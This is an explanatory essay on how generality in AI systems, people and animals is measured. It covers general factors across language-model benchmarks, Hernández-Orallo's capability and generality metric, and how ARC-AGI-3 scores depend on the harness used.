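share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

For ten tests with correlations of 0.5, the share is 55%. The formula never gives less than 1 ÷ n, so even five unrelated tests would give a share of 20%. Small sets of tests therefore tend to give higher shares than large ones.

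In language models, a single general factor explains a larger share of the variation in test scores than the 40% to 50% that psychologists typically find in people. Ilić and Gignac took scores for 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a dominant factor in Danish-language tests, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one in a broad collection of benchmark results called WILD, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one in tests of creativity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest share, based on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

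| Study | What it compared | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models on 12 tests | 66% |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | Models on 8 Danish-language tests | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Models on the WILD benchmarks | Almost 70% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models in 6 domains of creativity | 81.5% |
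| Krakauer | 19 models on 5 tests | 90% |

These results don't mean that one number fully describes a model. The analysis of WILD found up to three components larger than chance would produce. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of text). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that study covered 29 models, and comprehension explained the most variation, at 33%. Comprehension correlated with reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43), so the three factors were distinct but tended to rise together.

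Model size is probably one reason. The same review reports a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values). Ilić and Gignac likewise found that larger models had more general ability, with diminishing returns.

A general factor can arise without a single mechanism inside each system. Krakauer reviews an alternative that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. If two tests each depend equally on ten independent processes and share five of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5 without any general ability. Tasks that share subtasks could produce the same pattern. Almost every office task involves reading instructions, so a system that learns to read instructions properly will improve at nearly all of them.

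### Correlated abilities can still be separate

The high shares for AI also partly reflect which models researchers compare. Human test-takers are usually of similar ages, but a sample of language models can range from weak early ones to strong recent ones. As Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, and developers train on overlapping text and aim at the same benchmarks.

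To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a sample contains equal numbers of models from two generations. The older models average 30% on each of five tests, and the newer ones average 70%. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, each pair of tests still has a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component explains 84% of the variation. This is in the same range as the published results, though the invented sample has no general ability apart from the difference between generations.

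Statistical checks may not reveal whether a common factor comes from mixing weak and strong generations of models. *AGC-Bench* repeatedly drew 60 of its 83 models at random and found nearly the same factor each time, which is good evidence that no handful of models produced the result. But if the full sample mixes generations, almost any 60 of its models will too.

A better check is to compare models of about the same age. Krakauer did this with four tests and found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. By then some developers were building models that specialised in long chains of reasoning. A second component seemed to separate tests that reward a deep search for the answer from tests that reward broad recall. As Krakauer acknowledges, four models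 are far too few to establish a trend, but the drop would be expected if developers had begun to improve some abilities faster than others.

The same caution applies to horizontal and vertical generality. Suppose someone measured both in a hundred language models and found a correlation of 0.9. The result would be useful for prediction, since a model that could help with more kinds of work would probably also need less help with each, but it would not show that the two were the same thing. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make her taller.

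The sample would also leave out the systems that best separate the two dimensions, such as calculators, driverless taxis and cats. It would contain only language models, which are all trained on text about nearly every subject. Adding a few hundred of the missing systems could weaken the correlation a lot without changing anything about the language models.

More convincing evidence would come from changing one thing about a model and measuring what else changes. For example, a developer might give a model a notebook and tell it to check its work before submitting it. If the model then finished more of its tasks alone but couldn't help with any new ones, its vertical generality would have increased without its horizontal generality. Training the same model on an unfamiliar language might increase only its horizontal generality, by letting it help with new kinds of work that it still couldn't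 finish alone.

### From abilities to tasks

Even a perfect profile of abilities would not measure either kind of generality. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs that researchers infer from the results. In tailcalled's terms, abilities, like fields of knowledge, are inputs to work, whereas horizontal and vertical generality concern the work itself.

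tailcalled's own examples show how far apart the two can be. A pocket calculator could earn at most two points for arithmetic and one for speed with numbers in *A Definition of AGI*, a total of 3%, yet it contributes to two of the three tasks on tailcalled's list. A cat couldn't follow the instructions for most of the tests, but it completes the third task without any help.

To predict task performance from a profile, an evaluator would have to know which abilities each task requires, how much of each, and whether one can replace another. The system also has to use its abilities together and at the right time. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing a system on the actual work before deploying it, and using its cognitive profile to help explain any failures.

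## Mazes, letter series and image recognition: generality apart from capability

An average score doesn't show whether a system failed on the hardest tasks or on trivial ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) uses task difficulty to split general intelligence into two measures, capability and generality. Capability is roughly how difficult a task an agent (a person, animal or program) can do. Generality is how evenly the agent succeeds on tasks up to that level.

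The team wanted a measure that would apply to one agent at a time. The general factor describes a group of test-takers, so it can change whenever the group does. Anyone can copy an AI program many times, so copies of a program with an odd mix of abilities could fill a sample and make the others look like the exceptions. A measure avoids this problem if it uses only one agent's results and a difficulty scale that comes from the test items themselves.

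The variance of an agent's scores can be a misleading measure of its evenness, though it is the obvious one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine two agents that each solve 15 of 24 items, divided into six groups of four. One agent gets something right in every group, so its variance is low (0.016). The other fails two groups completely, so its variance is high (0.203). The first therefore looks more general, but it fails every item from one of four subject areas, however easy, while the second does consistently well on easy items and fails mainly on hard ones. Sorting the items into different groups would also change the variances, even if the agents' answers stayed the same.

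### Capability, spread and generality

The new measures start from a plot with difficulty, h, on the horizontal axis and the agent's average success at that difficulty, ψ(h), on the vertical. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this an agent characteristic curve. It usually slopes down to the right. They calculate four quantities from it:

Ψ (capability) = area under the curve = ∫ ψ(h) dh

H (mean difficulty of the items solved) = (∫ h × ψ(h) dh) ÷ Ψ

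S (spread) = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

generality = 1 ÷ S

These formulas weight every difficulty level equally, however many items it contains. Spread measures how uneven an agent's successes are across difficulties. For example, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above it has a capability Ψ of 5, and the mean difficulty H of what it solves is 2.5, so 2H − Ψ is zero and so is the spread. If the agent lost some easy successes and gained as many hard ones, its capability would stay at 5, but H would rise, and so would the spread.

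The table compares four agents on a scale from 0 to 10, all with a capability of 5.

| What the agent solves | H | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| A share that falls steadily from 100% at 0 to none at 10 | 3.33 | 2.89 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Half of the items at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

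The last column allows comparisons between tests with different scales. If q is the highest difficulty on the test, an agent with a flat curve has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), and the most uneven agent possible has twice that. Normalised generality is then:

normalised generality = 1 − S² ÷ (Ψ × (q − Ψ))

The published equation also contains a square root, which can't be right as printed because the number under it is negative for every agent more general than one with a flat curve. Without the root, scores range from −1 to 1, as the paper describes. Taking the root of the absolute value and then restoring the sign would give the same range, but the agent in the second row would score 0.82 instead of 0.67. The averages below could be on either scale.

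High generality makes an agent predictable. If a perfectly general agent solves one item, it also solves every easier one, and of two perfectly general agents, the more capable can do everything the other can. Spread is easier to interpret because it has the same units as difficulty. When the rate at which success declines with difficulty follows a bell-shaped (normal) curve, the spread equals that curve's standard deviation. In that case, an agent with a capability of 20 and a spread of 2 would succeed on about 84% of items at difficulty 18 and 16% at difficulty 22.

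The formulas don't force a trade-off between the two measures. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier report on the same metric, plots two agents whose curves have nearly the same shape, with one about four units further to the right. Their capabilities are 10.5 and 14.5, and both have a spread of 0.25.

A curve can be flat because an agent has a 50% chance of solving every item, or because it always solves one kind of item and never another. The 2018 report separates unreliability from narrowness by counting an item as solved only if the agent is expected to get it right often enough, say 70% of the time. The unreliable agent's capability then drops to zero, while the narrow agent's stays the same. This method requires either repeated trials or a good estimate of the agent's chances, but many tests give each person only one try at each item.

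### People, programs and macaques

In the largest test of individual people, 496 participants solved Elithorn's Perceptual Mazes by finding a route through a lattice that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The 23 mazes ranged in difficulty from 8.88 to 19.41, on a measure based on features such as maze size, dot density and the number of steps. Mean normalised generality was 0.31, and its correlation with capability was 0.03, so the better solvers were about as general as the others.

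About 13% of the participants, or 66 people, scored below zero, which means they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that they may have used strategies that suited only some mazes, such as grabbing the nearest dots or staying near the middle. Luck could also explain these scores, because with only 23 mazes, one careless mistake on an easy maze matters a good deal. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in results, so an analysis that looked only for a general factor would have missed that some individuals were very general.

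The letter series test used puzzles such as "a, c, e, g", where the next letter is "i". It had 20 items that required the next letter and 15 that required a missing one. The difficulty of a series depended on the simplest program that could produce it, measured by both the program's length and the logarithm of the number of steps it took to run. The team reused results from 48 people and added 12 computer programs.

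Two of the programs could continue only series based on regular steps through the alphabet. Their capabilities were high, between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most people because they solved some hard series of this kind and failed on easy ones that followed other patterns. Programs that always gave the same letter did badly on both measures, except that the one that always answered "a" looked fairly general because a few easy puzzles happened to have that answer. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs to fit examples and wasn't built for letter series, was near the middle of the human range on both measures. Among the people alone, mean normalised generality was 0.45 and its correlation with capability was 0.36.

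Some of the capability on such tests is assumed. In the 2018 report, the average person's curve for a set of these puzzles has an area of 9.86, but seven of those units come from assuming that people would solve every series below difficulty 7. That assumption is reasonable for people but would be a mistake for a program like the two above, which might fail on the simplest series.

For image recognition, the team used data from an earlier study that compared 1,472 people, five macaques and six artificial neural networks. Each participant saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second, then chose between two clear pictures, such as a zebra and a dromedary. Difficulty depended on how the picture was distorted. People were the most capable and the most general, followed by the network GoogLeNet v3. People and monkeys always scored above 0.6 on the easiest images, but none of the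 networks did so consistently.

The correlation between capability and generality here was 0.92, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from it. The images covered a small range of difficulty, so a group that recognised nearly all of them would have a curve that stayed high and then dropped at the end of the scale, which would make it look general as well as capable. The results were also averages for only eight groups, which varied greatly in size. The networks were image classifiers from the 2010s, so their results are poor evidence about current AI.

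The team also tested 419 classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into categories, on a set of 150 iris flowers. Each classifier had to identify which of three species a flower belonged to from the length and width of its petals and sepals. Hernandez-Orallo's published code page lists 473 classifiers, but the analysis dropped those with accuracy below 35%, about what guessing would achieve. The correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 on one difficulty scale and 0.11 on another, even though both used the same classifiers and answers.

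These and most of the study's other results were:

| Test | Who took it | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Distorted images | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, difficulty from similar flowers | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
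| Iris flowers, difficulty from a decision tree | 419 classifiers | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari games, difficulty from a human player's scores | 23 AI systems | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games, difficulty from the players' ranks | 23 AI systems and the human | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Other video games | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

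The team also analysed two computer chess championships, using each opponent's final score to measure how hard it was to beat. At Reykjavik in 2005, the program Zappa won every game except a draw against Fute, which lost all its other games. A perfectly general winner would have beaten the weakest opponent. The paper describes the 2015 championship at Leiden as showing higher generality than Reykjavik, but its summary table gives Leiden the lower generality figure. Both of Leiden's figures in the table match those for letter series, so this may be a copying error.

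### Does generality weaken as capability rises?

The correlations bear on an old claim about human intelligence, that the general factor explains less of the variation in test scores among more able people. Spearman, who proposed the general factor, found that test scores had an average correlation of 0.78 in a group of people of low ability but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. This pattern is now known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One explanation is that a deficit in some central process holds back everything a person does, whereas people without such a deficit can be good at some things and mediocre at others.

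*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reviews objections to the law. Abler people may find ordinary test items so easy that they solve them mechanically, without much general reasoning. When Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the less able group in 1995, the abler group had the higher correlations, the opposite of what the law predicts. The psychologist Arthur Jensen pointed out that scores tend to vary less within abler groups, which leaves less variation for any factor to explain. Hernández-Orallo also looked for the law in a 2015 competition between video game programs and in a population of very simple artificial agents. It appeared in neither, though the results didn't clearly support the opposite law.

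In their 2021 study, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues restate the claim for individuals. If the law held, more capable agents would have lower generality. Only the first iris result gives much support to this prediction. Most of the other correlations are close to zero or positive, and the researchers conclude that their evidence doesn't support the law in this form.

Spearman's original claim could still be true. If some able adults solved every maze up to a high level but only simple letter series, and others did the reverse, each person could be perfectly general on each test, but scores on the two tests would be negatively correlated. The maze, letter and flower experiments each used one kind of problem, so they can't detect specialisation between kinds. The video games and the primate tests are more relevant because they cover different tasks, and their correlations range from −0.17 to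 0.14. But their difficulty scales came from the scores of players or primates, which makes it harder to tell whether a result reflects the agents or the scale.

A group of perfectly general individuals would be enough to produce a general factor. The 2018 report calculates that if all members of a group were perfectly general, and their capabilities followed the same bell curve as the difficulty of the items, results on any two items would correlate at about 0.47 on average. Scores on tests made by grouping the items at random could correlate above 0.99. But a group of agents with flat curves at different heights could also produce high correlations. A strong general factor among language models is therefore weak evidence that any one of them is general in this sense.

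Efficiency may explain why capability and generality sometimes rise together. The 2018 report simulates 200 individuals with random results on 200 items, and the correlation between their capability and generality is −0.01. Keeping only individuals that solve at least half of the items raises it to 0.08. Harder items are assumed to take more effort, and keeping instead only individuals that use less than twice the minimum effort for their level of capability raises the correlation to 0.39. Applying both rules raises it to 0.62. An animal with a small brain, or a program with a small computing budget, gets the most successes for its effort by handling the easy cases first. That would favour generality whenever the tasks were equally common and equally rewarding. If one difficult task brought a much larger reward than the rest, as driving a taxi might, the same pressure would favour a specialist.

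### The choice of difficulty scale

The two iris results differ so much because the two scales define difficulty differently. On the first scale, a flower's difficulty is the share of its ten most similar flowers that belong to other species. On the second, it is the number of yes-or-no questions about the flower's measurements needed to classify it with a decision tree.

The first scale favours one method of classification. A program that assigned each flower to the most common species among its ten closest matches would get nearly every flower right when fewer than half of the matches belonged to other species, and nearly every flower wrong when more than half did. Its curve would be almost a perfect step at 0.5, so it would be almost perfectly general by construction. The most general classifier in the study had a capability of 0.525, close to that step. The most capable one, a neural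 network, reached 0.797 by also succeeding, though less evenly, on many of the flowers whose closest matches were misleading. The negative correlation may therefore arise partly because classifiers score as less general when they depart from the method on which the scale was based.

Methods of this kind classify well over 90% of iris flowers correctly, so fewer than 15 of the 150 can lie in the upper half of the scale. Since every level of difficulty has equal weight, those few flowers determine half of the maximum capability. The choice of scale also changes which methods rank first. On the first scale, a neural network was the most capable and a decision tree hybrid the most general, whereas on the second, a linear discriminant was the most capable and a support vector machine the most general.

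Stretching a difficulty scale can change how agents rank on capability, even if the items stay in the same order. In the earlier example, the agent that solves everything up to 5 and the agent that solves half of everything up to 10 both have a capability of 5. If the evaluator squares all the difficulties, so that the scale runs from 0 to 100, their capabilities become 25 and 50. If the evaluator takes square roots instead, they become 2.24 and 1.58. Normalised generality changes less. It stays at 1 and 0 for these two agents, and for the agent whose success falls steadily it moves from 0.67 to 0.60 with squaring or 0.75 with square roots.

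A scale may also fail to capture what makes a task hard for a particular agent. In the odour test, rats had to recognise a new scent among as many as 71 they had already met, and difficulty was the number of earlier scents. Most rats had nearly flat curves, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that rats have a fixed memory capacity beyond which performance collapses. The rats might still have been consistent in some other way, for example by confusing scents that smelled alike, and could then have looked quite general on a scale of similarity.

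Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unfamiliar in people. Such a system would look uneven on a scale based on what people find hard. Knowing this is useful to a client, who has to guess from human experience which jobs are safe to hand over. But the unevenness would not show that the system was disorganised inside, since people might look just as uneven on a scale based on what the system found hard.

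A newer approach, *General Scales*, replaces the single difficulty score with a separate score for each kind of demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates every item in a large battery on 19 dimensions. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science on a scale from 0 to 5, which means its chance of success falls to 50% on items that demand that level of knowledge, provided their other demands are lower. This estimate uses 16,108 items. The item ratings don't depend on which other models took the test. They also show how much of each ability a task requires, which a profile of the system's abilities leaves out. A failure on an item with high demands in several dimensions can still have more than one explanation.

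### Evenness and depth

Generality in this metric is closer to horizontal than to vertical generality, but it doesn't match either exactly. A perfectly general agent might be able to do only very simple tasks, as long as it could do all of them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of an assistant that does a wide range of simple things and nothing else. It would have plenty of horizontal generality but might be unable to finish any job worth delegating.

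The metric measures depth only if difficulty tracks what it takes to complete a task, which the difficulty scales in these experiments mostly don't do. A program that learned to read blurrier X-rays would score as more capable on a scale of distortion, but it would do no more of a radiologist's job, which also includes asking about the patient's history and deciding whether to order another scan. Mazes and letter series are even further from whole jobs. Dhar and colleagues argue that abstract intelligence tests fail to predict how well language models do practical work such as summarising and coding.

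Suppose instead that difficulty is the number of subtasks a system must do without help, from 0 to 10, and that half of the tasks at each level are in bookkeeping and half in event planning. One system completes every task with up to five subtasks in both fields, and none with more. Another completes every bookkeeping task and no event planning. Both have a capability of 5, but the first has a spread of 0 and the second a spread of 5. The metric therefore rates the first system as perfectly general, despite its shallowness. The second can take over all of a firm's bookkeeping, but its normalised score is zero, the same as a coin-tosser's.

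Drawing a separate curve for each field solves the problem. The bookkeeping specialist then has capabilities of 10 and 0, and the other system has 5 and 5. On this difficulty scale, capability within a field measures vertical generality, and evenness across fields is closer to horizontal generality. The time a skilled person needs for a task could also serve as the scale, and it is easier to measure than the number of subtasks.

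Task granularity remains a problem, though a smaller one. The metric averages results at each difficulty level before adding the levels together, so fifty extra copies of an easy task that the system can do won't raise its capability much. But an evaluator who divides a hard project into ten easy tasks still replaces one hard item with ten easy ones.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also suggest that, when an agent has to learn a task, the difficulty could depend on how much demonstration and teaching it receives. They note that some skills depend on others, as finding food depends on recognising it. An agent that could find food only because someone else recognised it would not count as a generalist.

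### Insects, chickens and a Rubik's Cube

Similar questions came up in an informal online dispute, where one participant argued that intelligence and generality are largely independent. The participant's main example was insects, which are highly general because they find food, avoid predators and reproduce, but aren't very intelligent. The same participant argued elsewhere that someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but no more general, and that people are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general.

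The objector asked whether a chicken has general intelligence. It can attempt a wide range of tasks, but it does them poorly, and many of them worse than chance. A chicken given a shuffled Rubik's Cube would be less likely to solve it than a robot arm turning the faces at random. The objector concluded that a system with great generality and no intelligence would be indistinguishable from one with neither. The first participant conceded that generality and intelligence can't be completely independent when one of them is zero, but maintained that they could otherwise be largely independent. The objector agreed that insects were a good example.

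The metric supports that compromise. An agent that solves nothing has a capability of zero and a spread of zero, so the formula for generality divides by zero. Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out that if generality were defined more loosely, as similar success on all tasks, an agent that failed at everything would count as completely general. However, an agent with a low capability above zero can have any normalised generality from −1 to 1.

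The Rubik's Cube is a poor test of the chicken's generality because it is so hard that even a perfectly general agent with low capability would fail. The random robot is also a poor standard, since the cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements and, at one turn a second, the robot would need more than a trillion years on average to solve it. Failures on easy tasks would be much stronger evidence against the chicken's generality. The objector gave an example of such a failure in insects, though not as an objection: male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, which they mistake for females. Telling a female from a bottle seems easy to people, but whether it is easy for a beetle depends on the difficulty scale, and beetles had little reason to become good at it before bottles existed.

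The choice of tasks also matters. An insect might do well at nearly all the tasks in its own life up to a modest level of difficulty, but its curve would be flat at zero on a list of office tasks. The claim about chimpanzees loosely fits the results of the primate test battery, since capability and generality had a correlation of only 0.14 across people, chimpanzees and orangutans. However, a battery that other apes can take leaves out most of what people can do.

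The participant who defended insects also used "generality" to mean something these experiments don't measure. This participant thought a mouse is general because it learns by predicting what it will sense next, and that an artificial mouse could probably be scaled up to human intelligence quite easily. That is a claim about a system's potential, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish from the skills an agent already has. They tested only existing skills.

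## Unfamiliar games: generality as the ability to learn

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. The test is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, while most tests measure what a system can already do.

In the games of ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The paper divides the work into four parts: exploring, building a model of how the game behaves, deciding what to aim for, and planning and carrying out the moves. For example, if a key press moves a block and makes a shape elsewhere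 rotate, the player has to find out whether the rotation matters.

The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. They contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall, and some things pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

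The designers also tried to avoid the near-duplicates that distort fixed task lists. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, which would suggest that the games were too similar. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and mostly work in different ways. The foundation tests leading AI models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

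### Scoring and human testing

A level counts only if the player completes it. The score then depends on how many actions the AI used (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to 115%

If people need 20 actions, an AI that also needs 20 scores 100%, one that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. The foundation normally stops the AI at five times the human number. (Its published equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for the games.)

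Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI can't make up for an unfinished level by being very fast on the others.

This scoring combines efficiency with completion, which can hide vertical generality. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, while an agent that matches humans on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, even though only the first agent can finish the game alone.

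To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of groups of ten, but not of a typical person. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

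### Skill and learning

The idea behind the benchmark comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). The paper argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in the necessary knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. Chollet's example is a program that stores past situations with the right action for each and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game, but it would be no better prepared for a different task.

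Playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing how to play. We can't infer the same about a chess program, which may contain only the results of its programmers' thinking. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

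Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated scope of tasks, given how far those tasks differ from what it has met before. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge, one that masters a game in ten minutes is more intelligent than one that needs a thousand hours.

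Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A program that checks every position in noughts and crosses |
| Local ("robustness") | New examples of a known task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad ("flexibility") | Unforeseen situations across related tasks, without further human help | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
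| Extreme | Entirely new tasks across many domains | People |

He reserves "generality" for extreme generalisation over tasks within human experience. "Universality" would cover every task anyone could practically tackle in our universe, which he does not consider a reasonable goal for AI.

The scale involves both of tailcalled's dimensions. Moving from local to broad generalisation mostly requires vertical generality, since the system has to deal with surprises that a person would otherwise handle. Moving from broad to extreme generalisation also requires horizontal generality.

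*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle, which would make the benchmark narrower than the definition.

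Part of that aptitude may be visual. People look at a picture of the game, whereas the models in OpenAI's tests received each grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text and did not reproduce people's efficiency advantage on the originals. The comparison is rough because some puzzles are inherently spatial and could not be copied exactly, but it suggests that people owe some of their lead to good eyesight and a lifetime of looking at objects, which in Chollet's terms are prior knowledge and experience.

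### Is learning a third dimension?

Horizontal and vertical generality describe what a system can do at a given time, while learning ability describes how quickly that changes. Suppose two systems can complete the same hundred tasks. Engineers trained one separately for each task over several years, and the other learned them all in a week of practice. They have the same horizontal and vertical generality on these tasks, but only the second is likely to cope with the next hundred.

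An evaluator could capture the difference by adding those new tasks to the list and giving both systems the same amount of practice. Learning ability would then appear as generality over the added tasks, and practice would be another limited resource, like time or money.

The ability to learn would probably appear more in the vertical scores than in the horizontal ones. A system may be able to contribute to a new task without learning anything. For example, a calculator from 1975 can help someone compare the costs of two streaming services, a task that didn't exist when its makers built it. Completing a new task usually does require learning, because someone has to find out what is peculiar to it. ARC-AGI-3 gives no credit for contributing to a level, so a high score is evidence that a system can complete new tasks of this kind alone.

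A system can also learn quickly but only within a narrow range of tasks. For example, it could learn any new board game from ten matches and be unable to learn anything else. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022), however, argues that on Chollet's definition a more intelligent system is also more general, since it can acquire a broader range of skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* separates the ability to learn from the range of tasks when it maps definitions of AGI. One axis runs from systems that can do tasks to systems that can learn to do them, and the other shows which tasks count.

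Learning ability is therefore best treated as a cause of both kinds of generality. It is still worth measuring separately, because nobody can list in advance all the tasks a system will meet.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

At launch, the leading AI models could hardly play the games. The highest score in the foundation's revised paper of April 2026 was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. If each game had five levels, an agent that completed only the tutorial level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored about 6.7%.

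Much simpler programs had done better in an earlier preview, though on only three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture. The program explored as many possibilities as it could to find a winning combination. The squared penalty for extra actions is meant to discourage this kind of search.

The models' scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with a harness called the Provider Adapter.

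The foundation originally avoided elaborate harnesses because a designer can write a strategy into one. When it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, the results didn't carry over reliably to other games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. The official set-up instead gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carried each model's replies forward from turn to turn.

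In July, OpenAI pointed out that this set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The set-up also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, a record of that length holds at most 42 grids, and people need about 50 actions for a single late level of one public game. A model could therefore lose its record of the start of a level before it reached the end.

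OpenAI changed both settings for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by keeping the private reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

The Provider Adapter applies the same two methods. With the Standard harness, by contrast, Astra had to choose what to write in its visible notes if it wanted to remember anything. The foundation tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

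| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

### What the model did and what the harness did

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. The foundation thinks the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the Standard harness, which the foundation still uses to compare models from different companies.

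The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. The headline overstates the harness's role, however. When OpenAI gave Sol retained reasoning and compaction, it scored only 38.3%, even though it was playing the easier public games. Astra scored close to 100% on the private games with the same kind of help.

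Astra's score doesn't divide neatly between reasoning and harness either. Moving from no reasoning on the Standard harness to maximum reasoning on the Provider Adapter adds 63.4 points. If the reasoning changes first, it adds 27.5 points and the harness adds 35.9, but if the harness changes first, it adds 61.5 and the reasoning adds only 1.9. Each makes up for the lack of the other, so the share due to either depends on which changes first.

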